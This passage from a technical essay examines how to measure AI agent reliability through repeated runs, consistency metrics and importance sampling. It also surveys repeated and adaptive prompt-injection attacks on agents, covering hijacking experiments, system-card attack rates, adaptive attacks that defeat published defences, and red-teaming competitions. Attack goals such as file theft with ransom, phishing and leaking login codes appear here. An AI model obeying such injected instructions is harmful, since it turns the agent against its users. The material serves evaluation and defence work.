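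Fixing failures as they appear doesn't avoid the limit. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which programmers removed the bugs from a program one at a time. After the first repair, it still failed on 98% of inputs. Two more repairs brought this down to 0.26%, but the next three only reduced it to 0.08%. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in a military command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70.

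Faults with a high rate show up first, so each repair leaves a program whose remaining faults are rarer, take longer to find and individually matter less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They also note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that a long run without failures afterwards seems to be the only way to gain confidence that it didn't. A changed system prompt probably deserves even more suspicion, since it can affect every request the agent receives.

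These results limit what testing alone can show, and safety engineers broadly accept them. Littlewood writes that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

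A more practical approach is to add a separate check on the agent's choices. If the agent picks the wrong file in 3% of deletions and the check misses 1 wrong choice in 1,000, only about 1 deletion in 33,000 goes wrong. Testers can establish both rates with a few thousand runs. But multiplying them is valid only if the check is no more likely to fail when the agent does. Pan and colleagues say that engineers should not multiply reliabilities without evidence of this, and cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. A second copy of the model would be a poor checker, because file names that led the first copy to a wrong choice may well do the same to the second. A rule in ordinary software that blocks the deletion of any signed document is easier to justify, since its errors have little to do with the model's.

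### What the model assumes

All the formulas above assume that runs are independent once p is fixed. But an agent with a lasting memory may repeat today what it did yesterday, an overloaded server can spoil fifty runs in the same hour, and agents that share a test environment may influence each other, as a later section describes. When runs are correlated, 100 of them contain less information than 100 independent ones, and the bound of 3/n is too low. Restoring the same starting state before every run removes some of the dependence.

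The model also assumes that p stays the same during testing and later use. Butler and Finelli note that if p varies over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest, which takes even more testing. Because a new model or prompt can change an agent's p, Pan and colleagues treat reliability evidence as something that expires, and Richard and colleagues recommend setting the expiry conditions in advance.

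Drift during the test can look like a difference between cases. If testers finish all ten runs of one case before starting the next, and the provider changes the model halfway through, the later cases will seem to have a different p. Running every case once, then every case a second time, and so on, spreads the effect of the change across all cases.

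## Experiments that repeat ordinary tasks

Agents also fail when nobody is attacking them, and several research groups have repeated the same tasks many times to see whether those failures recur. Ordinary tasks suit this because benchmarks offer hundreds of them with automatic scoring. The studies found both systematic and random failures, but which kind seems more common depends heavily on how each study counted them.

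### Ten runs of the same benchmark

The pass@5 figures in the previous section come from a study by Bjarnason and colleagues, who built six agents by pairing each of three models with each of two harnesses. Each agent attempted the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from software projects. It attempted every task ten times at the model's recommended temperature and ten times at temperature zero, which made 60,000 runs across the six agents. A repair counted as successful if it passed unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code behaves correctly.

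Most published scores rest on one run per task. Here, the best and worst of ten such scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and temperature. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% in one harness. A developer who compared single scores before and after a change could easily mistake such a gap for an improvement. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, a developer needs 9 full passes of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points, and 36 passes for a gain of 1 point.

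An agent's scores would vary even more between runs if it had the same chance of solving every task. For the agent in the previous section, which solved 34.4% of the tasks, the standard deviation would then be about 2.1 points, compared with the measured 1.5. Ten scores give only a rough standard deviation, but this one fits the agent's pass@5 and pass^5 figures, which also suggest that many tasks come out the same way nearly every time.

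Temperature zero did not make the runs identical. The spread didn't shrink for any of the six agents and grew for four of them, although ten runs are too few to conclude that temperature zero increases the spread. DeepSWE-preview's score in the simpler harness also fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Setting the temperature to zero for repeatability may therefore noticeably change the agent being tested without making its results repeatable.

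The traces usually diverged within the first 1% of their length. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to part of the Django web framework. The two runs matched for 93 tokens, then the model wrote that it would "search" for the code in one and "check" it in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file and later put the new method in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the task. The choice of verb may not have caused the bad edit, since the runs had many later chances to differ.

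### A score for consistency

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They defined twelve metrics in four groups: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA, which require browsing the web and working with files, and 26 airline requests from τ-bench. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it.

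The metric closest to the subject here is outcome consistency. For one task it is

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that fail. (The paper uses the share that succeed, which gives the same result.) The agent's score is the average over all tasks. If a task fails in half the runs, p = 0.5 and the score is (1 − 1)² = 0. If it never fails, p = 0 and the score is (0 − 1)² = 1. A task that fails in one run out of ten scores 0.64.

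A task that always fails also scores 1, so an agent that fails every run of every task counts as perfectly consistent. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 long office tasks in real business software, and the best models fully completed only 3.8% of them. An agent with a true average success rate of 3.8% must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.85, however its successes are spread over the tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time could score anything from 0 to 1.

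The consistency score is only partly independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe all their metrics as independent of it. In their data, some models scored as more consistent on harder GAIA tasks, probably because they failed those tasks every time. The score is still useful if it is reported with the success rate.

Five runs also make agents look more consistent than they are. When p is 0.5, five runs can't split evenly, and the score averages 0.2 instead of 0. Scores based on different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable. The researchers also corrected a mistake in this calculation after an early preprint, so it's worth checking which version older figures come from.

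A wrong answer key can make failures look systematic, because a competent agent will be marked as failing on every run. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Removing the faulty tasks raised the models' accuracy considerably but did not reliably raise their consistency. This is what one would expect if many of the faulty tasks had produced the same wrong verdict each time. Testers should read the task and the scorer before they report any failure that recurs on every run.

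Across the models, accuracy rose steadily over two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, especially on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed modest even for the newest models. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but perform them in a different order. Most models coped well when the researchers made tool calls fail at random, but several did much worse on GAIA when the researchers reworded the instructions. Testers can miss that weakness completely if they use only one wording, however many times they repeat the task.

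### Failures that gather on a few inputs

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, looked for structure in very rare failures. They replaced the names and numbers in nine school arithmetic problems with blanks, so they could generate about 100,000 versions of each. They tested three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The models gave single answers without tools, so the study doesn't directly test agents, but it could cover far more inputs than would be practical in an agent study.

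In three of the examples, one value of one blank accounted for most of the failures:

| Model | Value present in the failures | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 1 as the water term in a ratio of sugar to water | 86% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2/7 as the fraction of balls that are blue | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 35 as an area | 81% |

The first model tended to convert cups of water into teaspoons when the ratio contained a 1, although the problem didn't call for conversion. The second got simple multiplications by 2/7 wrong, giving 12 as two sevenths of 84.

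These examples are among the clearest. To measure concentration more generally, Kim and colleagues calculated the share of failures that would have to move to other values for the failures to be spread evenly. For the most uneven blank in each problem, this share ranged from 21% to 98% across 17 combinations of model and problem, with a median of about 87%. The researchers left out combinations with too few failures to analyse.

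A value can appear in most failures even if most inputs containing it succeed. Suppose a model fails on 1 input in 1,000, and 2/7 is one of 20 equally common fractions. Even if 82% of the failures contain 2/7, only about 1.6% of the inputs with 2/7 fail. The fraction would be only part of the trigger, and the tester would still have to find the rest, such as the number it multiplies.

### Sampling the risky inputs more often

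Rare failures take fewer runs to measure when they are concentrated in certain inputs. To estimate a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error one-tenth that size, testers would need about 10 million runs if they drew inputs evenly. Importance sampling needs fewer because testers draw more of the inputs that are likely to cause failures, then give each of those results less weight to compensate.

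Suppose 1% of the email assistant's deletion requests involve two files with nearly identical names, and the assistant picks the wrong file in 30% of those cases but makes no other mistakes. Its true failure rate is 0.3%. In 1,000 ordinary requests, testers would see about 3 failures, but anything from 0 to 7 would be unsurprising. If they instead make half of the 1,000 requests similar-name cases, they will see about 150 failures. These cases are now 50 times as common as in real use, so each failure counts as 1/50 of a failure. The 150 failures therefore count as 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%, and the estimate will usually fall between 0.26% and 0.34%.

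Kim and colleagues identified the risky values during testing instead of specifying them in advance. Their program first sampled all values equally often, then raised the probability of the values found in failing inputs and sampled again, repeating this for several rounds. In the best case, it matched the precision of even sampling with 156 times fewer runs. On another problem, it reduced the number of runs only about fourfold in one setup and sixteenfold in another, because the reduction depends on how concentrated the failures are.

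The method suits red teams because it lets them use the failures they find to estimate how often failures occur. It works only if testers know how often each kind of input turns up in real use and keep testing the inputs that seem safe. In the example, a tester who dropped the ordinary requests would miss any unexpected failure on them, even though it would count 99 times as much as a failure on a similar-name request.

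### Failures that scatter as tasks get longer

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They asked how much of a model's error comes from consistently doing the wrong thing and how much from doing different things on different runs. Statisticians call the first part bias and the second variance:

error = bias² + variance

The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. Roughly, bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely the answers scatter around their average. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to each option. For SWE-bench tasks, they used the unit tests. If a test fails with probability p, its bias² is p² and its variance is p(1 − p). These add up to p, so variance makes up 1 − p of the error. It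 accounts for none of the error on a test that always fails, and 90% of the error on one that fails in a tenth of the runs.

Over a whole set of tests, the variance share is the sum of p(1 − p) divided by the sum of p. Hägele and colleagues found that this share rose with reasoning length and the number of actions in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. On SWE-bench, tasks that took more actions also had more failed tests. A higher failure rate p would by itself lower the variance share, so the formula alone doesn't explain the rise.

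Longer tasks are usually harder, so the researchers also compared runs of the same task. They split the runs at the median number of actions and found similar scores in both halves, but a much higher variance share in the longer half. This rules out differences between tasks as the cause, but it doesn't prove that length increases variance. An agent that has gone wrong will often take more actions, so the extra length may be a result of the failure rather than its cause. In support of this explanation, the variance share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when the researchers let models reason for longer on a set of science questions.

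Hägele and colleagues conclude that future accidents are more likely to resemble industrial mishaps than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, but their measure can't quite support this. If an agent copied a customer database to the same outside address in 30% of its runs and behaved perfectly in the rest, its variance share would be 70%, even though every failure was identical and might well have one cause. The researchers also note that their tasks had well-specified goals, and that bias could dominate if developers trained a model toward the wrong objective.

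The variance on the multiple-choice questions includes more than sampling, because the researchers changed the worked examples in the prompt between some runs. A model that reliably failed after certain examples would therefore appear inconsistent. By the definitions used here, that would be a systematic fault, even though nobody had isolated the condition that triggers it.

### Whether the two findings conflict

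The choice of measure alone could produce the disagreement. Kim and colleagues counted a failure only when a majority vote over many answers was wrong, with ties counted as failures. If a model gives a wrong answer 5% of the time, a vote over 16 answers will almost never fail. Voting therefore removes most sporadic failures before anyone looks for a pattern. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that failures became more concentrated as they added votes. Hägele and colleagues saw a related effect when they averaged several answers to a question. The variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but in theory averaging doesn't change the bias.

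Agents A and B from the previous section show how far the measures can differ. Both fail in 5% of runs over 100 cases, but A always fails on the same 5 cases, while B fails at random across all 100. Another agent, E, fails every time on 1 case, fails with probability 0.05 on each of 80 others, and never fails on the remaining 19.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Agent E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in one run | 5% | 5% | 5% |
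| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Variance share of the error | 0% | 95% | 76% |
| Cases that fail a vote over 16 runs | 5 | almost none | 1 |

A researcher could correctly conclude from variance that agent E's failures are mostly random, or from majority votes that practically all of them come from a single input.

Task length probably also contributes. The arithmetic problems take only a few steps, and Hägele and colleagues found the least scatter on short tasks. But the two studies don't use a common scale, so it's impossible to say how much of the difference is due to length.

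The models are a weaker explanation. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had less scattered errors than smaller ones on easy questions and more scattered errors on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Size alone therefore doesn't predict whether a model's errors will be more or less scattered. Rabanser and colleagues tested more recent models and found that smaller ones were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. That is some evidence that newer and larger models still fail sporadically, although outcome consistency also counts successes and so isn't the same measure as error scatter.

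Scoring the same long agent runs both ways would test this directly. The 30 runs per SWE-bench task would be enough to count the unit tests that fail in most runs and calculate their share of all failures.

Single-run figures matter more for estimating the harm a deployed agent could do, because the agent can't try an irreversible action, such as deleting a contract, sixteen times and then choose the majority result. Hägele and colleagues likewise note that averaging is impractical when actions can't be undone. Majority votes are more useful to a developer who wants a list of repeatable faults to fix.

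### Crossing conditions to find a cause

Repeating one setup shows how often a failure occurs but seldom why. Testers can learn more by repeating the task under every combination of the conditions they suspect, which is called a crossed design. Bjarnason and colleagues crossed models with harnesses, and their average scores at the recommended temperatures show the benefit:

| Model | nano-agent harness | R2E-Gym harness |
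|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.4% | 23.9% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |

The last two models look equally good in R2E-Gym, but Devstral-2 scores almost 29 points lower there than in the other harness, far more than chance could explain. The other two models did better in R2E-Gym, so the problem must lie in how Devstral-2 and R2E-Gym work together, not simply in the harness. Part of the reason might be that the R2E-Gym setup allowed 100 tool calls per run and the other allowed 500. The traces would show whether Devstral-2 kept hitting the limit.

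The same reasoning works for a single failed task. If it fails with one model in every harness, the model is the most likely cause. If it fails for every seed, model and setting, the cause is probably something all the combinations share, such as the environment, the scorer or a common part of the harness. If the failures follow no pattern across the combinations, sampling is the most likely explanation. Testing three models, two harnesses and two temperatures with ten runs each takes 120 runs of one task, so most teams will want to reserve such repeats for serious failures.

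In *PreAct*, Li (2026) tested combinations of conditions to find out why an agent with a memory might get worse with use. PreAct is a system for agents that operate a phone or computer through its screen. When the agent completes a task, PreAct turns the run into a small program and replays it the next time, without calling the language model at each step. Before every action, the program checks that the screen looks as expected, and if it doesn't, the agent takes over.

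Such a memory can turn a sporadic failure into a systematic one. A program for adding a contact might press Save with the name field still empty and reach its last step without detecting the error. If that program were stored, the agent would fail in the same way every time it used it. PreAct therefore resets the environment, runs each new program from the start and stores it only if a separate scorer confirms that the task is done.

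Li tested the system on phone, desktop and web benchmarks, with this check on and off, and with the store either empty or already filled by the agent. Results improved over repeated runs with the check and got worse without it, which suggests that faulty stored programs caused the decline. The difference was only 1.75 to 2.6 tasks per benchmark. It went in the same direction on all three, but that would happen by chance one time in four, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Changing the wording of prompts and a few handwritten safeguards, which are often the first things a developer tries, made little or no difference.

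### Repeating safety prompts

Refusals can also vary between runs. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, borrowed stress testing from engineering and repeatedly sent identical safety prompts to a model. An unsafe response, such as helping with a harmful request, counted as a failure. These were also single replies without tools.

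In a calibration phase with one model, Broadwater collected 100 replies to each prompt at each temperature. About 5.5% of the replies were failures at temperature zero, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to zero reduced the failure rate by only roughly a quarter.

Broadwater takes the failures at temperature zero as a sign of non-deterministic behaviour. They may be, but the pooled rate doesn't show it, for the same reason that a 5% failure rate can't distinguish agent A from agent B. The failure counts for each prompt would show whether the behaviour is non-deterministic.

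For the main comparison, Broadwater gave about 225 prompts to four models, including GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B. The conventional test used 3 replies per prompt at temperature zero, while the deeper test used 100 at zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. He reports that the models looked similar in the conventional test but differed substantially in the deeper one.

Part of this follows from arithmetic. A prompt with p = 0.05 will pass all three tries about 86% of the time, so a shallow test misses most such prompts. But three replies to each of 225 prompts can measure the average failure rate fairly well, without underestimating it. Collecting fewer replies at higher temperatures also creates a problem. Broadwater reasons that failures show up sooner at higher temperatures, but 20 clean replies only show that p is below about 14%, compared with about 3% for 100. A clean record at 0.8 is therefore much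 weaker evidence than one at zero, even though the model is more likely to fail at the higher temperature.

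## Experiments that repeat attacks

Broadwater sent the same harmful requests repeatedly. An attacker can also change the attack after each failure. Researchers have tested both approaches with prompt injections and found that in some cases the attack succeeds quickly, while in others it fails hundreds of times.

### The 2025 hijacking experiments

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published experiments on agent hijacking, its term for indirect prompt injections that make an agent carry out an attacker's task. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests in AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging service Slack and a bank. In each test case, the agent receives an ordinary task from its user and then reads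 data containing an attack, which succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. The agent used the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo.

The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The institute's staff and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the workspace tasks and tested them on held-back tasks, so an attack couldn't succeed just by exploiting quirks of the tasks it was written for. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three environments. The model had a weakness across many tasks that the existing attacks had mostly failed to exploit.

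The staff also looked at repetition, using five malicious tasks:

- sending a harmless email to a stranger
- downloading and running a malicious script
- sending a stranger a two-factor login code
- sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was meeting that day
- emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom

On a single try, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. After the staff tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

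### What 57% and 80% imply together

If every attempt had a 57% chance of success in every case, three attempts would break 92% of cases and 25 would break practically all of them, but about a fifth withstood all 25. An attack that fails 25 times probably has less than about an 11% chance of success per attempt, so the resistant cases can't have contributed much to the 57%. If they contributed nothing, attacks on the other 80% must have succeeded about 71% of the time on average (0.57 / 0.80). Most cases were therefore close to systematic failures, while a minority rarely or never failed.

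Some of the resistant cases may have been faulty. If the agent never opens the file containing the attack, for example, repeating the attack won't help. The U.S. AI Safety Institute reduced this risk by fixing bugs in AgentDojo's tasks and removing some poor ones, and it released the revised code as *AgentDojo-Inspect*. A scripted agent that obeys every injection, like the "reckless" one that Wang and colleagues used, would show whether the attack could succeed in each case.

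The averages also don't show where the attacks failed. Four of the five malicious tasks might eventually have worked with every user request and the fifth with none, or each task might have failed with a fifth of the requests. In CAISI's results for single tasks, running the malicious script, one of the most dangerous attacks, was also one of the most reliable on a first try, while stealing the files had a low success rate. A developer who saw only the 57% average would miss this difference.

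The low rate for the file-theft attack is not very reassuring either. The attack has many steps, and under a rule that requires the agent to complete the task, a run could count as safe even if the agent sent out the files but failed to write the ransom note.

### Success rates in system cards

A system card is the report a developer publishes on how it tested a model. Some cards now give attack success rates for several numbers of tries, so the same kind of calculation is possible for newer models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* quotes figures at 1, 10 and 100 tries from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The table compares these figures with two simple models.

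| Tries | Measured | Every case has the same p | 37% of cases never fail, the rest have p = 0.075 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

A shared p predicts the result at ten tries fairly well, but its prediction for 100 tries is far too high. The last column fits all three figures, but two of them are inputs, so only the middle row tests it. The 37% may have a very small p rather than being immune.

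The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, shows the same flattening on tasks where it operates a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reports that attacks succeeded on 17.8% of first tries and had broken 78.6% of cases by the 200th. If every case had the same 17.8% chance of breaking on each try, 25 tries would have broken more than 99% of them.

For the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used a newer benchmark that it built with Gray Swan, the British and American institutes and other developers. Claude models had been scoring close to the maximum on the benchmark it replaced. The new benchmark has 28 scenarios in which an injection could cause irreversible harm, such as destroying data or moving money. Its 1,130 attacks came from people who had tried to break frontier models, and the organisers kept those that worked across several models. Anthropic tested its own models without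 additional safeguards, but it tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards.

| Model | 1 try | 15 tries | 15 tries if every case had the same p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

All three models fail less often than the shared-p prediction, but the gap is clear only for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable GPT-5.6 model. Opus 5 fails so rarely that rounding could explain its gap. If its true rate on one try were 0.15%, the prediction for 15 tries would be 2.2%, almost exactly what Anthropic measured. At rates this low, 15 tries are too few to show whether the failures come from a few weak cases or are spread over all of them.

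Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, it matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card but refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared.

OpenAI's published averages can't be turned into a curve of success against number of attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, as of August 2026, indirect injection attempts in OpenAI's own tests succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% against Terra and Luna, two other models in the GPT-5.6 family. If an attacker sent each attack 15 times, Sol's average would be consistent with at least one success in 4% to 44% of cases, depending on how the failures are distributed across cases.

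The two companies' tests also rank these models in opposite orders. In Anthropic's test, attacks succeeded within 15 tries 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. Differences in how the failures cluster can't fully explain this, because a success rate of 2.94% per try gives at most about 36% over 15 independent tries. The attacks or scenarios must have differed in difficulty, so a buyer shouldn't compare one company's percentage with another's.

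### Resending an attack and improving it

Resending the same text to an agent in the same starting state measures how often the attack succeeds through random sampling alone. Each case keeps the same success probability p, and the success curve flattens once the weak cases have broken. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure and changes the text, so every try is a new test case with its own p. Because later tries depend on earlier ones, the formula for the probability of at least one success in k independent tries no longer applies. An adaptive experiment measures whether a working attack exists and whether this attacker can find it.

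A benchmark with a fixed collection of attacks, such as the one in the Opus 5 card, falls in between. Anthropic describes the benchmark's figures as the chance that an attacker "finds a successful attack" within k tries, which suggests that the tries use different texts. But nobody rewrites those texts in response to the model's replies.

CAISI tried both resending attacks and searching for better ones. Resending the attacks 25 times raised the success rate by 23 percentage points, while search raised it by 70. These results don't prove that search is the stronger method, because CAISI didn't report how often the old attack would have succeeded within 25 tries. Its 11% success rate would have stayed the same if the attack always worked in a few cases and never in the rest, but would have risen to about 95% if every try in every case had an 11% chance of success.

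Work on defences provides stronger evidence for search. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by the user to make a model break its own rules). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues blame this on weak tests, which used fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose attack programs not adjusted to the defence. When they adapted their own attacks to each defence, most success rates rose above 90%.

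Two of the defences use prompts to keep the model focused on the user's task. One marks the trusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted data. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but an automated search succeeded over 95% of the time. More than 500 participants in a competition also found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second. By chance alone, repeating attacks with a 1% success rate would reach 95% only after about 300 tries per case, and only if every case were equally vulnerable.

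The study can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers tested them on different benchmarks. They also gave their attackers a lot of computing power. However, they checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely fooled the scorer, so the main finding is hard to dismiss. A success rate near zero on old attacks is poor evidence that a defence works.

After an adaptive attacker succeeds, testers can find out how much was luck by resending the successful text many times from a clean start. If it works 20 times out of 25, the attack is reliable, but if it works only once, the attacker mostly got lucky. The search's overall success rate doesn't measure that reliability. For example, an attacker who fails 100 times and then finds a text that works on each of the next 100 tries has an overall rate of 50%, although that text may well work every time.

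### Hundreds of tries against the same scenarios

The Opus 5 card also gives figures for repeated attacks on each scenario. For coding and computer use, Anthropic made 200 attempts per scenario with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks through search and reinforcement learning. For browsing, Anthropic used attacks from professional red teamers in 129 web environments, with 10 attempts in each. The table shows results without additional safeguards and with the models' extended reasoning on. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded, and the last column gives the number expected to break if every scenario had the same p.

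| Test | Model | Successful tries | Scenarios broken | Expected with a shared p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 14 |
| Browsing | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 |
| Browsing | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 126 |
| Browsing | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 12 |

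Attacks on Opus 5 succeed at nearly the same rate in coding and computer use, but the successes are distributed very differently. In computer use, all of the roughly 15 successes occurred in one scenario, where the attack worked on about 7.5% of tries. The other 13 scenarios had no successes in 2,600 tries, so a developer should start with the vulnerable scenario. In coding, about 45 successes were spread over 13 scenarios, an average of 3 or 4 per 200 tries, and it would be much harder to tell whether a repair had worked.

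The browsing results show a similar contrast between models. Opus 5 failed in only 11 environments, where the attacks succeeded on about 43% of tries. About 12 attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, in 9 environments, which is close to what chance would produce if all 129 environments were equally weak. Five reruns would probably reproduce one of Opus 5's failures but not one of Sonnet 5's.

An adaptive attacker can complicate these comparisons because its learning can create clusters of successes. Once Shade finds a good attack on a scenario, it can use similar ones for its remaining tries, and that scenario will collect many successes even if others were just as weak at the start. This matters less for the browsing test, where the environments already contained the attacks.

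The coding result may also make Opus 5 look safer than it is. Anthropic optimised the attacker on the same 40 scenarios but against earlier models, then used it on Opus 5. CAISI found that attacks written for a particular model can succeed far more often than attacks reused from earlier tests. The coding results for older models are another reason for caution. VentureBeat reported no successes in 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a coding environment, yet attacks on Opus 4.8, a later model, succeeded in 23 of 40 scenarios. The attacker may have improved or the model may have become weaker, and the published rates alone aren't enough to tell which.

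Anthropic also tested browsing with its strongest safeguards, which combine a filter on incoming data with a second model that blocks dangerous actions. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in the 129 environments. Since about 1,290 tries produced no successes, the average chance of success per try, p, is below roughly 0.23% across those environments. Each environment had only ten tries, however, so p in any single one could still be about 25%. Anthropic doesn't describe any attempt to tailor the attacks to these safeguards, and such tailoring broke most of the defences in Nasr and colleagues' study.

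### Whether one success or the rate matters more

Security testers tend to care whether an attack ever works. Nasr and colleagues, for example, write that they aim to learn whether a defence is effective, not how hard it is to break. They don't think a defence provides real security if a day on a cluster of commodity processors can defeat it.

An operator estimating risk needs to know how often attacks work. Anthropic's post on browser agents reports that an adaptive attacker who made 100 tries per environment succeeded in 1.4% of all attacks against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. Like the 5% that agents A and B share, this figure is less useful to a security tester because it doesn't show in how many environments at least one attack succeeded.

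Much of the disagreement depends on whether the harm repeats. If each success causes a new fraudulent payment, the expected loss depends on the total number of successes, however they are distributed. In the browsing test without safeguards, Opus 5's expected loss would be about four times Sonnet 5's, with 48 successes against 12. If the first success reveals a password and later ones add nothing, the number of broken environments matters more, and the models are almost equal on that measure, at 11 and 9.

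The number of tries an attacker gets also matters. With one try per target, the two measures are the same by definition. With a few tries, they stay close if p is low even for the most vulnerable cases. For example, ten tries at p = 0.01 give an average of 0.10 successes and a 9.6% chance of at least one. A low average p doesn't guarantee that p is low in every case. Opus 5's average of 3.7% in the browsing test came from a few environments where it failed almost half the time.

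With a large budget, the two views agree only if p is close to 0 or 1 in nearly every case, as with agent A, because repetition then changes little. They differ most on sporadic failures. An operator might accept these failures because the rate is low, but a persistent attacker can exploit them.

An attacker can also try the same attack on many agents. Anthropic points out that a single malicious web page can compromise any agent that reads it. If 100,000 agents read the page and each has a 0.002 probability of obeying it, about 200 will obey. The operator can use this rate to estimate the number of victims, and the security tester can be practically certain that there will be at least one.

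In practice, the one-success measure depends too much on very rare events. When Anthropic added filters to Claude Mythos 5 in the coding test, the share of successful tries fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The filters probably did not create three new weaknesses. A scenario counts as broken after one success in 200 tries, so a few lucky tries can change the total noticeably.

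Anthropic considers its own tests generous to the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the system and repeated tries make detection more likely. The second point can be put into numbers. Suppose each failed try is noticed with probability d, and the operator then blocks the attacker. The chance of success before that happens is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01 and each failed attempt gets the attacker stopped with probability d = 0.1, the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is about 9%, even if they never give up voluntarily. If nobody monitors failed attacks, d is zero and the attacker eventually succeeds.

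But an attacker can practise on a private copy of the same product and use only the best attack on the real target. The copy need not match the target exactly, since CAISI's new attacks worked in environments other than the ones used to develop them. The operator might then see a single attempt with an 80% chance of success, after hundreds of failures elsewhere. Limiting tries against the live system does little to stop this, and averaging the success rate over all the attacker's tries, including practice, would greatly understate the risk.

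## How many distinct faults lie behind many successful attacks

When one wording of an attack works, small variations of it often work too, so an attacker can turn a single fault into hundreds of successes. Developers can therefore learn little from a count of successful attacks about how many faults they have to fix. The problem is worst in public competitions and automated searches, which produce thousands of successful attacks.

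### Two public competitions

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan ran the month-long Agent Red Teaming Challenge, with sponsors that included the UK AI Security Institute. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. In one scenario, a shopping assistant had information showing that its user was 14 and was not supposed to buy a gun. More than 62,000 attempts made an agent break its rules, and every model failed in every scenario.

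Those successes are about 3.4% of the attempts, but the organisers report an average attack success rate of 12.7%. They divided by user sessions, and a session could presumably contain several attempts. The rate was 27.1% for indirect prompt injections and 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat.

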